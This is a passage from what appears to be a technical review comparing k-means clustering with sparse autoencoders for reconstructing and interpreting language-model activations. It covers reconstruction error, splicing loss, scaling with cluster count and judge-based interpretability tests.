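| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Not subtracting the mean had added 3 to 8 percentage points to the explained fraction. It mattered more at layer 4 because the mean activation there is larger relative to the variation around it. In the table, the unexplained fraction with 4,096 clusters at layer 4 was 19.6% of the uncentred total and 28.0% of the centred one. The error is the same in both cases, so the variance about the mean is about 70% of the average squared length, and the mean accounts for the other 30%. At layer 3 the mean accounts for about 22%.

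A second error affected the comparison more. Engels and Adam Karvonen, the SAEBench paper's first author, pointed out that the two sets of scores used different definitions of variance explained. Heimersheim had computed the pooled version for k-means, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia were per-token averages. Correcting the mean lowered the k-means scores only moderately, so most of the change in the ranking probably came from using the pooled definition for the SAEs too.

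After both corrections, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. This was comparable to the vanilla SAEs, which use the original ReLU design, but clearly below the better SAEs, which often explained more than 90%.

Engels's lower figure remains partly unexplained. Using Heimersheim's uncentred formula raised it from 60% to 72%, which reduced the unexplained fraction from 40% to 28%. The ratio of those fractions is 0.70, the same as in Heimersheim's layer 4 scores, so the missing mean could account for the whole difference between Engels's two numbers. But under the correct formula, Engels still had 60% where Heimersheim had at least 72%. Engels didn't give the layer or number of clusters for this run in the comments, and differences in training data could also contribute to the gap.

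### Using the centroids as a top-1 SAE

Heimersheim also tested a version in which each centroid supplies a direction and the code keeps an amplitude. The procedure subtracts the mean activation $\mu$, scales each centroid to length 1, and projects the activation onto all of these directions. It then keeps the largest projection, $\alpha$, and discards the rest. For a unit direction $u$, the squared error is

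$$\|(x - \mu) - \alpha u\|^2 = \|x - \mu\|^2 - \alpha^2 ,$$

so the largest positive projection gives the smallest error that any one of these directions can achieve. Heimersheim found that this version did slightly better than ordinary k-means, as one would expect when the amplitude is free. The improvement was small, which suggests that the amplitude adds little once an activation has one of several thousand labels.

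The encoder's rule for choosing a centroid can affect reconstruction error. In a forum reply, Heimersheim described picking the centroid with the largest dot product with the activation and returning that centroid unchanged. This may not be the nearest centroid, because the dot product also depends on the centroid's length. For an activation at $(1, 0)$ and centroids at $(1, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, the dot products are 1 and 5, so this rule would return $(5, 0)$ even though the other centroid equals the activation. The published k-means code avoids this problem by picking the nearest centroid.

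### Adding principal components

K-means has an L0 of 1, while the SAEs in the comparison had many active latents. Heimersheim found no way of assigning several clusters to each activation that improved much on a single cluster, so the closest comparison at a higher L0 was the hybrid that keeps some principal components and clusters the remainder. With 16,384 dictionary entries in total, including the components, and one million training activations, the corrected scores were as follows:

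| Principal components | L0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain k-means) | 1 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 51 | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 101 | 95.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 201 | 97.0% | 92.5% |

In the first version of the comparison, this hybrid beat the SAEs at most values of L0. After the corrections, it did roughly as well as the vanilla SAEs.

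That result reflects worse on the vanilla SAEs than the plain k-means score does. An SAE with 100 active latents can choose a different set of 100 directions for each token, while the hybrid uses the same 100 principal components for every token and adds one cluster. If they reconstruct activations equally well, choosing directions for each token adds little to the SAE's accuracy. It may still make the SAE more interpretable, since a principal component that is active on every token is hard to name.

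The hybrid is not good evidence about plain k-means. In the published code, even its clustering step keeps an amplitude, unlike plain k-means. With 500 components, the hybrid's score exceeds 99.9% simply because the activations have only 512 dimensions.

### Neither for nor against

Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was "neither evidence in favour of SAEs nor against". With L0 on a logarithmic axis, the k-means and SAE scores fell roughly on a straight line, so k-means did about as well as the SAEs' trend would predict if extended to a single active latent. A k-means score far above the line would have suggested that the activations form clusters that the SAEs did not capture, while a score far below it would have favoured the SAEs.

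Heimersheim was also cautious because the Pythia-70M SAEs might be weak, although limiting k-means to the same dictionary sizes should have kept the comparison fairly balanced. Another concern was that 16,000 clusters might explain much of the variance in almost any data, and a tentative run on random data suggested the same.

Karvonen and colleagues give another reason not to read much into a difference of a few points in variance explained. They consider a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary for an SAE but not sufficient. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts substantially better. Reconstruction therefore did not predict usefulness even among SAEs, which are much more similar to one another than to k-means.

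### A replication on GPT-2

Engels also tried k-means on GPT-2 activations, which have 768 dimensions. With 3,072 centroids, four times the number of dimensions, k-means explained about 87% of the variance. An SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%, so k-means left about 2.6 times as much variance unexplained. Engels used an exact nearest-centroid search to make k-means perform as well as possible, but warned that the results were preliminary.

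Engels also found that a top-k SAE needed about four active latents to match k-means on GPT-2, although one should be enough in principle. One possible reason is that gradient descent does not find the best SAE when only one or two latents can be active, while k-means may be easier to fit. If so, a comparison at L0 = 1 would understate what an SAE can represent.

Another forum user raised a related objection to Heimersheim's comparison. K-means passes over the same activations many times until the clusters settle, while SAE training may go through its data only once, which would give k-means an unfair advantage. Longer training might indeed have improved the SAEs. But k-means learned from at most one million distinct activations, and extra passes cannot make it memorize test activations that were not in its training data. Settling the question would require training both methods on the same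 activations until neither improved.

Engels had a broader doubt about small models. Their features often seem to concern individual tokens, which a single cluster label can capture well. In a larger model, an activation may belong to several clusters at once, which should give a sum of features a bigger advantage.

### K-means on Gemma and Llama

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues tested larger models, although they used plain k-means only as a baseline for their mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs). They measured reconstruction error on ten million activations from Wikipedia text, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared k-means and MFAs at three dictionary sizes with a public Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, and a public Llama Scope SAE.

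The reported error is the mean squared error per coordinate, which can be compared directly only within a layer. Within a layer, the ratio of two errors equals the ratio of the fractions of variance left unexplained, because the total variance cancels. The number in brackets is the k-means error divided by the SAE error.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, N = 1,000 | K-means, N = 8,000 | K-means, N = 32,000 |
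|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 (2.6) | 1.265 (2.1) | 1.104 (1.9) |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 (1.7) | 6.622 (1.4) | 5.966 (1.3) |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 (0.3) | 0.006 (0.3) | 0.005 (0.2) |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 (2.3) | 0.074 (1.9) | 0.066 (1.7) |

Outside Llama layer 8, k-means with 32,000 clusters had 1.3 to 1.9 times the error of the SAE. The gap is smaller than Engels found on GPT-2, so the results don't support the idea that k-means falls further behind as models grow. They don't refute it either, because Engels used about a tenth as many clusters and the error ratio also depends on how many latents the SAE has active (L0). A fair test would keep L0 and the ratio of dictionary size to activation size the same across models.

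In the Gemma comparison, the Gemma Scope SAE has about twice as many latents as the largest k-means dictionary has centroids. Each doubling of $N$ lowered the k-means error by only a few per cent, so matching the sizes would have narrowed the gap slightly without closing it.

MFAs did much better than k-means with the same number of regions:

| Model and layer | MFA, N = 1,000 | MFA, N = 8,000 | MFA, N = 32,000 |
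|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

At equal $N$, the k-means error was 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA error. At Gemma layer 6, the smallest MFA, with 1,000 regions, had an error of 1.098, while the largest k-means dictionary, with 32,000 clusters, had an error of 1.104. The smallest MFA also had the lower error at Gemma layer 18 and, narrowly, at Llama layer 22. At these layers, adding ten local directions to each region therefore reduced the error at least as much as using 32 times as many centroids. The MFA stores 11,000 vectors, about a third as many as k-means, though it also uses ten real numbers to describe each activation.

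We would expect this if activations vary smoothly within a region. Much of what k-means misses therefore seems to be low-dimensional variation around its centroids. We can't tell from this whether sparse features shared across the whole space, as in an SAE, cause that variation.

### An anomaly at Llama layer 8

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error in every setting, but their own results include two exceptions. At Gemma layer 18, the MFA with 32,000 regions had an error of 4.477, compared with 4.595 for the SAE. The gap was much larger at Llama layer 8, where every k-means dictionary and every MFA had lower error than the SAE, and k-means with only 1,000 clusters had less than a third of the SAE's error.

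The SAE's score looks out of place because its error falls by a factor of only 1.7 between Llama's layers 22 and 8, while the k-means errors fall by a factor of about 12 to 13 and the MFA errors by about 11 to 13. If the SAE had kept its layer 22 advantage over k-means with 1,000 clusters, its error at layer 8 would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.023.

Shafran and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The reported standard errors are below 0.0001, so sampling noise cannot produce a difference of this size. Without an explanation, the result at this layer is poor evidence that clusters reconstruct Llama's activations better than SAEs in general, particularly since layer 22 of the same model gives the opposite result.

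### The first position

Including or excluding the first token could affect all of these scores, because massive activations often occur there and can dominate the variance. Heimersheim's code keeps every position, so one activation in 128 comes from the start of a passage. Engels does not mention the first position in the comments on GPT-2, and Shafran and colleagues do not mention it in the appendix on their reconstruction test. The choice could matter in Llama-3.1-8B, where Delisle and Tan found that the first position accounted for most of the dominant direction's variance. Shafran and colleagues do not report scores both with and without that position, so it is unclear from their data whether it affected the result at layer 8.

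The PCA hybrid keeps the first principal component of Pythia's activations exactly, which removes all the error along the direction in which they vary most. This improved the score by only 0.3 points at layer 3 and 0.4 to 0.5 points at layer 4, so plain k-means had already reconstructed nearly all of the variation along that direction.

How much of the remaining variance k-means explains depends on how much of the total that direction holds. If it held 5% of the variance at layer 4, the score of 72.0% for 4,096 clusters would correspond to about 71% of the rest. If it held half, the score would correspond to only about 44%. Heimersheim's logs do not include the direction's share, so the corrected range of 72% to 87% may overstate how well k-means describes an ordinary token.

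### What more clusters would buy

If k-means had enough clusters, it would eventually match any SAE. The errors at Gemma layer 6 give an idea of how many it would need. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 clusters is five doublings, and the error fell from 1.530 to 1.104. The average fall per doubling is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1.104}{1.530}\right)^{1/5} \approx 6.3\% .$$

The rate was fairly steady, at about 6.1% per doubling from 1,000 to 8,000 clusters and 6.6% from there to 32,000. We can therefore summarize the three measurements by a power law,

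$$\mathrm{MSE}(N) \approx 1.104 \left(\frac{N}{32{,}000}\right)^{-0.094} .$$

K-means would need about 9.5 more doublings, or roughly 24 million clusters, to reach the SAE's error of 0.592. That is more than 350 times the number of latents in the SAE. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the estimate extrapolates from three points to a dictionary about 750 times larger than any Shafran and colleagues tested. The rate from the first three doublings gives 29 million clusters, and the rate from the last two gives 18 million.

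The gap varies widely by layer. The same calculation gives about 1.3 million clusters at Gemma layer 18, where the SAE's advantage was smaller, and more than 40 million at Llama layer 22. The benefit of adding clusters varies much less. Each doubling cut the error by 4.8% at Gemma layer 18 and 5.2% at Llama layer 22. In Heimersheim's experiment on Pythia, going from 4,096 to 16,384 clusters cut the error by 6.2% per doubling at layer 3 and 5.7% at layer 4.

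A geometric argument shows why adding centroids reduces the error so slowly. Suppose that activations fill a $D$-dimensional region evenly. Halving the distance between neighbouring centroids requires $2^D$ times as many centroids and reduces the squared error to a quarter, so the error is proportional to $N^{-2/D}$. An exponent of 0.094 corresponds to a $D$ of about 21, and the Pythia exponents give values between 21 and 24. Real activations are not evenly spread, so these values do not measure their true dimension, but they show that k-means improves as slowly as it would on data with about 20 independent directions of variation. That is far fewer than the 512 dimensions of Pythia's activations, but still too many to cover with centroids.

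An SAE or MFA can represent such variation by changing a few real numbers, while k-means has to add centroids. At 24 million clusters, k-means would have more centroids than Shafran and colleagues had test activations, and most centroids would not be the nearest one to any test activation.

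## What happens when a centroid replaces the activation

K-means usually has a larger squared error than an SAE, but we can't infer from that alone how much worse a language model would perform with the reconstructions. The information lost by clustering might be mostly detail that later layers never use, or it might be essential for predicting the next token. Splicing tests this by running the rest of the model on the reconstructions, but few people have tried it with clusters.

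### Small errors that do a lot of harm

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the error in one reconstructed activation. If $e$ is small, the KL divergence between the intact and the spliced model's predictions is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e ,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the predictions respond to small movements in each direction. Squared error is simply $e^{\top} e$. Suppose $F$ is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, perpendicular one. An error of length 0.5 along the first has a squared error of 0.25 and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. An error of length 3 along the second has a squared error of 9 but a divergence of only 0.045 nats.

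Neither k-means nor an SAE trained on squared error uses any information about $F$, but they make different kinds of errors. If "bank" in a story about a river and "bank" in a story about a loan fall into one cluster, later layers receive the same centroid for both and have to recover the difference from other positions in the text. An SAE can keep the two apart with one extra latent, even if the difference accounts for little of the variance.

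Squared error still predicts the rise in loss well within one family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. The relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. K-means differs from an SAE by much more than that change, so we can't safely estimate its loss from an SAE's curve.

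Explained variance and the model's loss after replacement can rank methods in opposite orders. In *ReSAE* (2026), one set of SAEs for Pythia-1.4B learned only the part of each activation that a linear map could not predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model's loss rose less when their reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once.

### What a zero baseline hides

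Gao and colleagues objected to the "loss recovered" metric because its baseline, a model with its activations set to zero, is too easy to beat. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. They also found that a language model would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. They prefer this second measure, although it requires knowing how the model's loss falls with compute.

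The baseline is low. In Gemma-2-2B, a score of 0 corresponds to about the same loss as giving every token the same probability. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of SAEBench results for a public SAE, lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the intact model and 12.44 when the layer 12 activations are zeroed. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$.

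Now suppose that we replace every activation with one fixed vector. The later layers would receive no information about the text, so the model would make the same prediction everywhere. The best it could do is predict each token with its overall frequency, and its loss would then be the entropy of those frequencies. We can estimate that entropy with Zipf's law, according to which the $r$-th most common token is $1/r$ times as frequent as the most common one. This gives about 7.6 nats if the text draws on 50,000 different tokens and 8.5 nats if it draws on all 256,000. On the scale for Gemma, those losses score

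$$\frac{12.44 - 7.56}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12.44 - 8.51}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.41 .$$

A reconstruction that carries no information about the text could therefore recover 40% to 50% of the loss. This is a rough upper limit, since real frequencies only approximately follow Zipf's law and an arbitrary fixed vector would probably produce a worse prediction than the best one. A score near 0.5 is still weak evidence that a reconstruction preserves information about the text.

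### Exemplar partitioning on Gemma-2-2B

Rumbelow ran SAEBench's "core" test, which measures reconstruction and splicing, on exemplar partitioning (EP) at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary had 203 regions. SAEBench expects an encoder and a decoder, so Rumbelow wrote an adapter that subtracts the common centre $\mu$ from an activation $a$, finds the region whose unit direction $b_j$ matches best, and keeps the length of the projection:

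$$x = a - \mu, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j\, x \cdot b_j, \qquad \hat{a} = \mu + \max(x \cdot b_{j^*}, 0)\, b_{j^*} .$$

EP needs the amplitude because its regions have directions but no typical length, so the scores below are for a code that includes both a region label and an amplitude. Replacing the amplitude with one fixed length per region could not increase the variance explained, but it could raise or lower the model's loss.

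Rumbelow tested both the exemplar and the mean of the region's members as the region's direction. The last column in the table is for the Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, taken from Neuronpedia.

| | EP, region means | EP, exemplars | Gemma Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size, N | 203 | 203 | 16,384 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 80.5 |
| Variance explained | 0.531 | 0.496 | 0.75 |
| Loss recovered | 0.524 | 0.455 | 0.99 |
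| KL score | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.99 |
| Spliced loss (nats) | about 7.5 | about 8.1 | 3.05 |
| Rise over intact model (nats) | about 4.5 | about 5.2 | 0.11 |

The KL score divides the spliced model's KL divergence from the intact model by the divergence after zeroing the activations, then subtracts the result from one. It therefore has the same weakness as loss recovered. The last two rows for EP were calculated from Rumbelow's scores and the intact and zeroed losses on Neuronpedia. The calculation assumes both tests used SAEBench's standard settings, which Karvonen and colleagues give as 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText. The token count on Neuronpedia matches those settings.

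Gemma's perplexity rose from 19 to about 1,700 when region means replaced its activations, compared with 21 when the SAE was used. EP left 1.9 times as much variance unexplained as the SAE did, but it raised the loss about 40 times as much. The variance ratio is less certain than the loss ratio because SAEBench's definition of variance explained may have changed between the two tests.

EP's loss recovered scores of 0.531 and 0.524 can't be compared directly with its variance explained, because the two scales have different zero points. Variance explained is 0 for a method that always returns the mean activation, whereas loss recovered is 0 for a method that returns nothing. EP's reconstruction always includes the common centre $\mu$, and restoring $\mu$ alone might recover a good part of the loss. Rumbelow does not report how much. The score for region means is barely above the rough ceiling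 for a fixed vector, and the score for exemplars falls within the estimated range of that ceiling. We can't tell from these scores how much the 203 regions contributed to the model's predictions.

The region labels still carry information, even if the centroids are poor substitutes for the activations inside the model. In Rumbelow's classification tests, a probe on the labels reached 82% of the accuracy of a probe on the full activations.

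Region means did better than exemplars on every measure in the table. Rumbelow builds regions around exemplars partly because a mean may lie where the model never produces an activation, and later layers could find such an input unusual. If that did any harm here, the benefits of averaging outweighed it. An exemplar carries all the peculiarities of one token in one passage, and averaging over a region's members removes most of them. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the adapter assigns each activation to the best-matching direction, so the means and the exemplars can put the same token in different regions.

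The SAE has about 80 times as many latents as EP has regions, and it uses about 80 latents for each token, while EP uses one region. EP's poor result may come from its small dictionary, its single active region, or both. Rumbelow also built an EP dictionary at the same layer with 20,295 regions, slightly more than the SAE has latents. However, Rumbelow gives core scores only for the dictionary with 203 regions.

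If each doubling of the dictionary helped EP as much as it helped k-means in Shafran and colleagues' tests on Gemma, going from 203 regions to 16,384 (6.3 doublings) would bring the variance EP explains to 66% to 69%, fairly close to the SAE's 75%. No comparable measurements exist for the loss, so with the larger dictionary it could be anywhere from a few tenths of a nat to several nats above the intact model's.

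### One centroid at one position

The researcher who built the k-means tree on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried a gentler kind of replacement, in addition to a test of whether a language model could tell real clusters from decoys. The procedure, called activation patching, changes the activation of a single token and lets the model continue the text:

1. Run the model on a prompt and stop after layer 20 at the last token.
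2. Replace that token's activation $x$ with $\mu + \|x - \mu\|\, u$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation of the data set and $u$ is the direction of a chosen centroid from that mean.
3. Run the remaining layers and generate a continuation. Later tokens can still draw on the altered activation, because the model stores what each layer computed at earlier positions.

The new activation is as far from the mean as the old one was, so this code contains an amplitude as well as a cluster label.

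In the first example, the prompt ended with `import java`. Without the patch, the model continued with `.io.InputStream` and then more Java imports. The patch replaced the activation with the centroid of a cluster whose members are mostly the token "org" in Java import paths. The model then continued with `.jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier`, the rest of a real package name that begins with "org", and went on to import `org.junit.Test`. In the second example, the prompt ended mid-sentence, after "was", and the patch used the centroid of a cluster of full stops at the ends of sentences. The model then produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence, instead of finishing the current one.

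These examples show that a centroid's direction can carry enough information for later layers to use. The output was coherent, and the patch overrode a good deal of evidence, since everything the model had computed from "java" up to layer 20 was still stored and available to later tokens. If later layers could not use the centroid, the model would be unlikely to have named a suitable package.

Two chosen examples don't show how often the patch works across the tree's 2,048 clusters, and it may produce nonsense for some of them. The examples also lack a control. Patching in one ordinary activation from the "org" cluster might have had the same effect, in which case averaging made no difference. Each cluster consists mostly of a single token, so the patch did roughly what editing the prompt would have done. Swapping between two clusters that contain the same word in different contexts would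 be a harder and more interesting test.

The patch inserts the centroid of another cluster and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match, whereas splicing inserts the centroid of the token's own cluster and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. A centroid that preserves the token's identity but nothing else can pass the first test and fail the second. Errors also accumulate in splicing because it replaces the activation at every position, while in the Qwen examples the other positions kept their original activations.

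Shafran and colleagues also tried using centroids to steer the model's behaviour. They moved the last token's activation part of the way towards the centre of a chosen region and judged the text the model then generated.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have replaced a language model's activations with plain k-means reconstructions, using thousands of clusters, and reported the loss. The closest method is the codebook method of Tamkin and colleagues (2023), which *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) summarizes. It adds a layer after each component of a transformer that replaces the component's output with the few learned code vectors most similar to it. However, the codebooks are part of the modified model, so a good result would not show that an ordinary model still works well when centroids replace its activations.

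The experiment would take little work or compute. Heimersheim's script already wraps k-means with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters in SAEBench's interface and saves the fitted clusters, but it records only the unexplained variance. Karvonen and colleagues report that the core test takes about nine minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card.

Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B would be a good place to test this replacement, because Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs there with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. K-means should use the same three dictionary sizes and the same training text. The largest size would need about four million activations to have 60 per cluster. The test passages should come from documents that neither method was trained on. The first run should replace each activation with the nearest centroid, unchanged, and a second could add an amplitude to measure its effect.

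Two simple baselines would make the results much easier to interpret. The first replaces every activation with the overall mean. If $H_{\text{mean}}$ is the resulting loss, the score

$$\frac{H_{\text{mean}} - H^*}{H_{\text{mean}} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

gives no credit for restoring the common centre. The second baseline replaces each activation with the average activation for its vocabulary item, regardless of context. If k-means did no better than this, the clusters would be preserving little that the model couldn't get from a table of tokens. Since scores hide so much, the experiment should also report the rise in loss in nats.

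The experiment should also compare k-means with an SAE that explains the same share of the variance. On GPT-2, Engels found that a top-k SAE with about four active latents matched k-means in this way. The sparsest SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues have about 20 active latents, so someone would have to train sparser ones. If k-means raised the loss more than the matched SAE did, its errors would lie in directions that affect the model's predictions more, and comparisons of squared error would have made k-means look better than it is. If k-means raised the loss less, a single centroid would preserve more of what the model uses than a sum of features with the same squared error.

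## Interpretability as judged by models and people

Besides measuring reconstruction error, Heimersheim skimmed the passages that best matched the Pythia-70M clusters and thought the clusters seemed "monosemantic" (each had a single meaning), much like good SAE latents. Heimersheim described this as only an impression. Two later experiments compared clusters and SAE latents quantitatively. Both favoured clusters by a wide margin, but both also treated clusters and latents differently.

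### Telling real sets from decoys

The researcher who built the k-means tree on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested in 2026 whether a language model could tell passages from one cluster from a mixture. For comparison, the researcher used a public SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the same layer. The procedure was the same for the SAE and for each of the tree's six levels, from 64 to 2,048 clusters:

1. For each cluster, collect the 20 passages whose activations lie closest to the centroid. For each SAE latent, collect the 20 passages with the highest latent values. Each passage consists of one marked token and up to 25 tokens on either side. Remove duplicates, and drop any cluster or latent with fewer than 20 passages.
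2. Pick one cluster or latent at random. Its 20 passages form the real set. Take one passage from each of 20 others to form the decoy set.
3. Shuffle the passages and show both sets, in random order, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which has to pick the real one.
4. Repeat this 500 times and count the correct answers.

The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE latents. Guessing would give 50%, so the gap in recognition is larger than the gap in accuracy. If the judge recognises the real set in a share $q$ of trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/2$, which makes $q$ about 94% for clusters and 58% for latents. With 500 trials, the standard error is about two percentage points for the SAE and less than one for the clusters, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

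Accuracy was already close to perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with 2,048. This suggests the test was too easy to measure how specific a cluster is. A decoy set from 20 different clusters might mark a mix of nouns, verbs and punctuation, so a judge could tell it from a set of 20 marked nouns without noticing anything else the nouns have in common.

Marking the token also helps any method that groups activations by token. If all 20 passages mark the word "in", the judge doesn't need to read the context. For an SAE latent that tracks the topic of a passage, the marked word might be different each time, so the passages could look like a decoy set even if the latent had a clear meaning.

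### How many candidates the top 20 came from

The researcher identified a bigger problem with the comparison. The top 20 passages for a cluster came from a much larger pool than the top 20 for an SAE latent:

| | Activations | Clusters or latents | Average candidates for each | Share shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, first level | 10.32 million | 64 | about 161,000 | 0.01% |
| K-means, last level | 10.32 million | 2,048 | about 5,000 | 0.4% |
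| SAE | 2.55 million | 65,536 | about 39 | 51% |

The row for the last level assumes that this level used the same activations as the first. The judge saw only the best examples of each cluster, but it saw about half of all the examples of a typical latent. Those included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

The tree results give a little evidence of how much this matters. The number of candidates fell by a factor of 32 between the first and last levels without a drop in accuracy. However, the clusters also became narrower, which may have made up for the smaller pool, and 5,000 candidates is still far more than 39.

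The average of 39 candidates per latent may be too low. If the 2.55 million counts tokens rather than individual latent activations, the average is 39 times L0, the mean number of latents active on each token. With an L0 of 50, a latent would have about 2,000 candidates, and the judge would have seen the top 1%. The test also dropped latents with fewer than 20 passages, which raises the average for the rest.

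A fair rerun would use the same text for both methods and match the number of candidates. The least compute-intensive way is to draw 39 members of each cluster at random and show the judge the 20 closest to the centroid. If accuracy for clusters then fell to around 79%, the difference in pool size would explain the gap. Giving each latent 161,000 candidates instead would take more compute, because with an L0 of 50 it would require about 210 million tokens, 20 times as many as the clusters used.

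The rerun should also match how often clusters and latents occur. Equal dictionary sizes don't ensure this, because the average cluster covers $1/N$ of the tokens while the average latent is active on $\mathrm{L0}/N$ of them. With an L0 of 50, the average latent in this SAE would be active on about one token in 1,300, so a k-means dictionary with about 1,300 clusters would be the closest match.

### Why the best examples of a cluster look alike

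Even with equal pools, showing only the top examples would favour clusters, because activations close to the same centroid must also be close to each other. Activations with high values on the same latent can be much further apart, since the latent measures them along only one direction.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, illustrates the difference. If two activations each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with a centroid, their similarity with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$, which is 0.62 for $c = 0.9$. Now suppose that two activations are each a sum of 32 equally strong, perpendicular features and share only one of them. Each has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, with the shared direction, but their similarity with each other is only 1/32, or 0.03. The judge would have to find one common feature among passages that otherwise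 differ. A latent's top examples are usually less extreme than this because the shared feature is especially strong in them, but their other features need not match.

An older experiment shows how easily top examples can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied sentence vectors from BERT, an early Google language model. They showed annotators the ten sentences that scored highest along a direction, or ten sentences drawn at random, and asked whether the sentences had anything in common. Two annotators looked at each set:

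| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as the model's own neurons. The samples are small, but both differ from random sentences by far too much to be chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that a convincing description in this setting does not distinguish a model coordinate from a random direction.

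The patterns also depended on where the text came from. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia were about historical events with dates. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to clustering. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction may come from the same small neighbourhood. To check this, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern.

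K-means groups nearby activations, so a high score in the decoy test could mean only that similar passages have similar activations, not that the cluster boundaries are meaningful. A simple control would be to pick activations at random and show the judge the 20 nearest neighbours of each. If the judge also recognised those sets 97% of the time, the score would be no reason to prefer centroids to arbitrary points. SAEs need controls too, because their latents can look interpretable even when the SAE is trained on activations from an untrained model.

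### Testing the whole range

The typical member of a cluster may look quite different from the members closest to its center. The slow improvement of k-means suggested roughly 20 dimensions. If a cluster filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 20 closest of 161,000 members would lie within about 64% of the radius, while half of all members would lie in the outermost 3 to 4%. A matched sample of 20 from 39 would reach 97% of the radius, so the judge would see members that are much more typical.

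Members far from the centroid matter more for k-means than weak activations do for an SAE. A weakly active latent adds little to the reconstruction, so misunderstanding it has little effect. In k-means, a description that fits only the central members would be wrong for many tokens, and the code would not show which ones.

The examples that activate an SAE latent most strongly can also fail to show everything it responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an image model. Images generated to activate one feature weakly showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Images generated to activate it more strongly consistently contained a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably label it a tennis ball feature and miss that it also responds to features of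 the court.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a test that covers the whole range of activation strengths and doesn't require a written explanation. They divided each latent's activations into deciles by strength. The judge sees five passages, four from the same decile and one intruder that doesn't activate the latent, and has to find the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

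Paulo and Belrose tested intruder detection on top-32 SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. The SAEs were trained on the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, rather than on the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance.

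That 13-point difference is relevant to the decoy test, where the judge may have seen half of each latent's range. The tasks and models differ, so we can't subtract it from the 18-point gap between clusters and latents, but it shows that weak activations alone could have an effect of similar size.

Language models were reasonable substitutes for people on this task. Across the 56 latents, scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated at 0.84 with the human scores. People generally scored the latents as somewhat more interpretable than the model did.

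The intruder test would be easy to adapt to k-means by ranking a cluster's members by distance from the centroid and dividing them into deciles. However, Paulo and Belrose marked random tokens in the intruder passages, so if every member of a cluster were the same word, the judge could find the intruder by looking for a different word. The test would be harder if the intruder were a passage from a neighbouring cluster with the same word marked.

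*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar change to the detection test, in which the judge had to reject passages that a text-comparison model rated as similar in meaning to the activating ones, rather than random passages. The activating passages came equally from the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of the range. Both changes would make the decoy test more informative, because the judge would have to recognise what separates a cluster from closely related text.

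### The interpretability fraction

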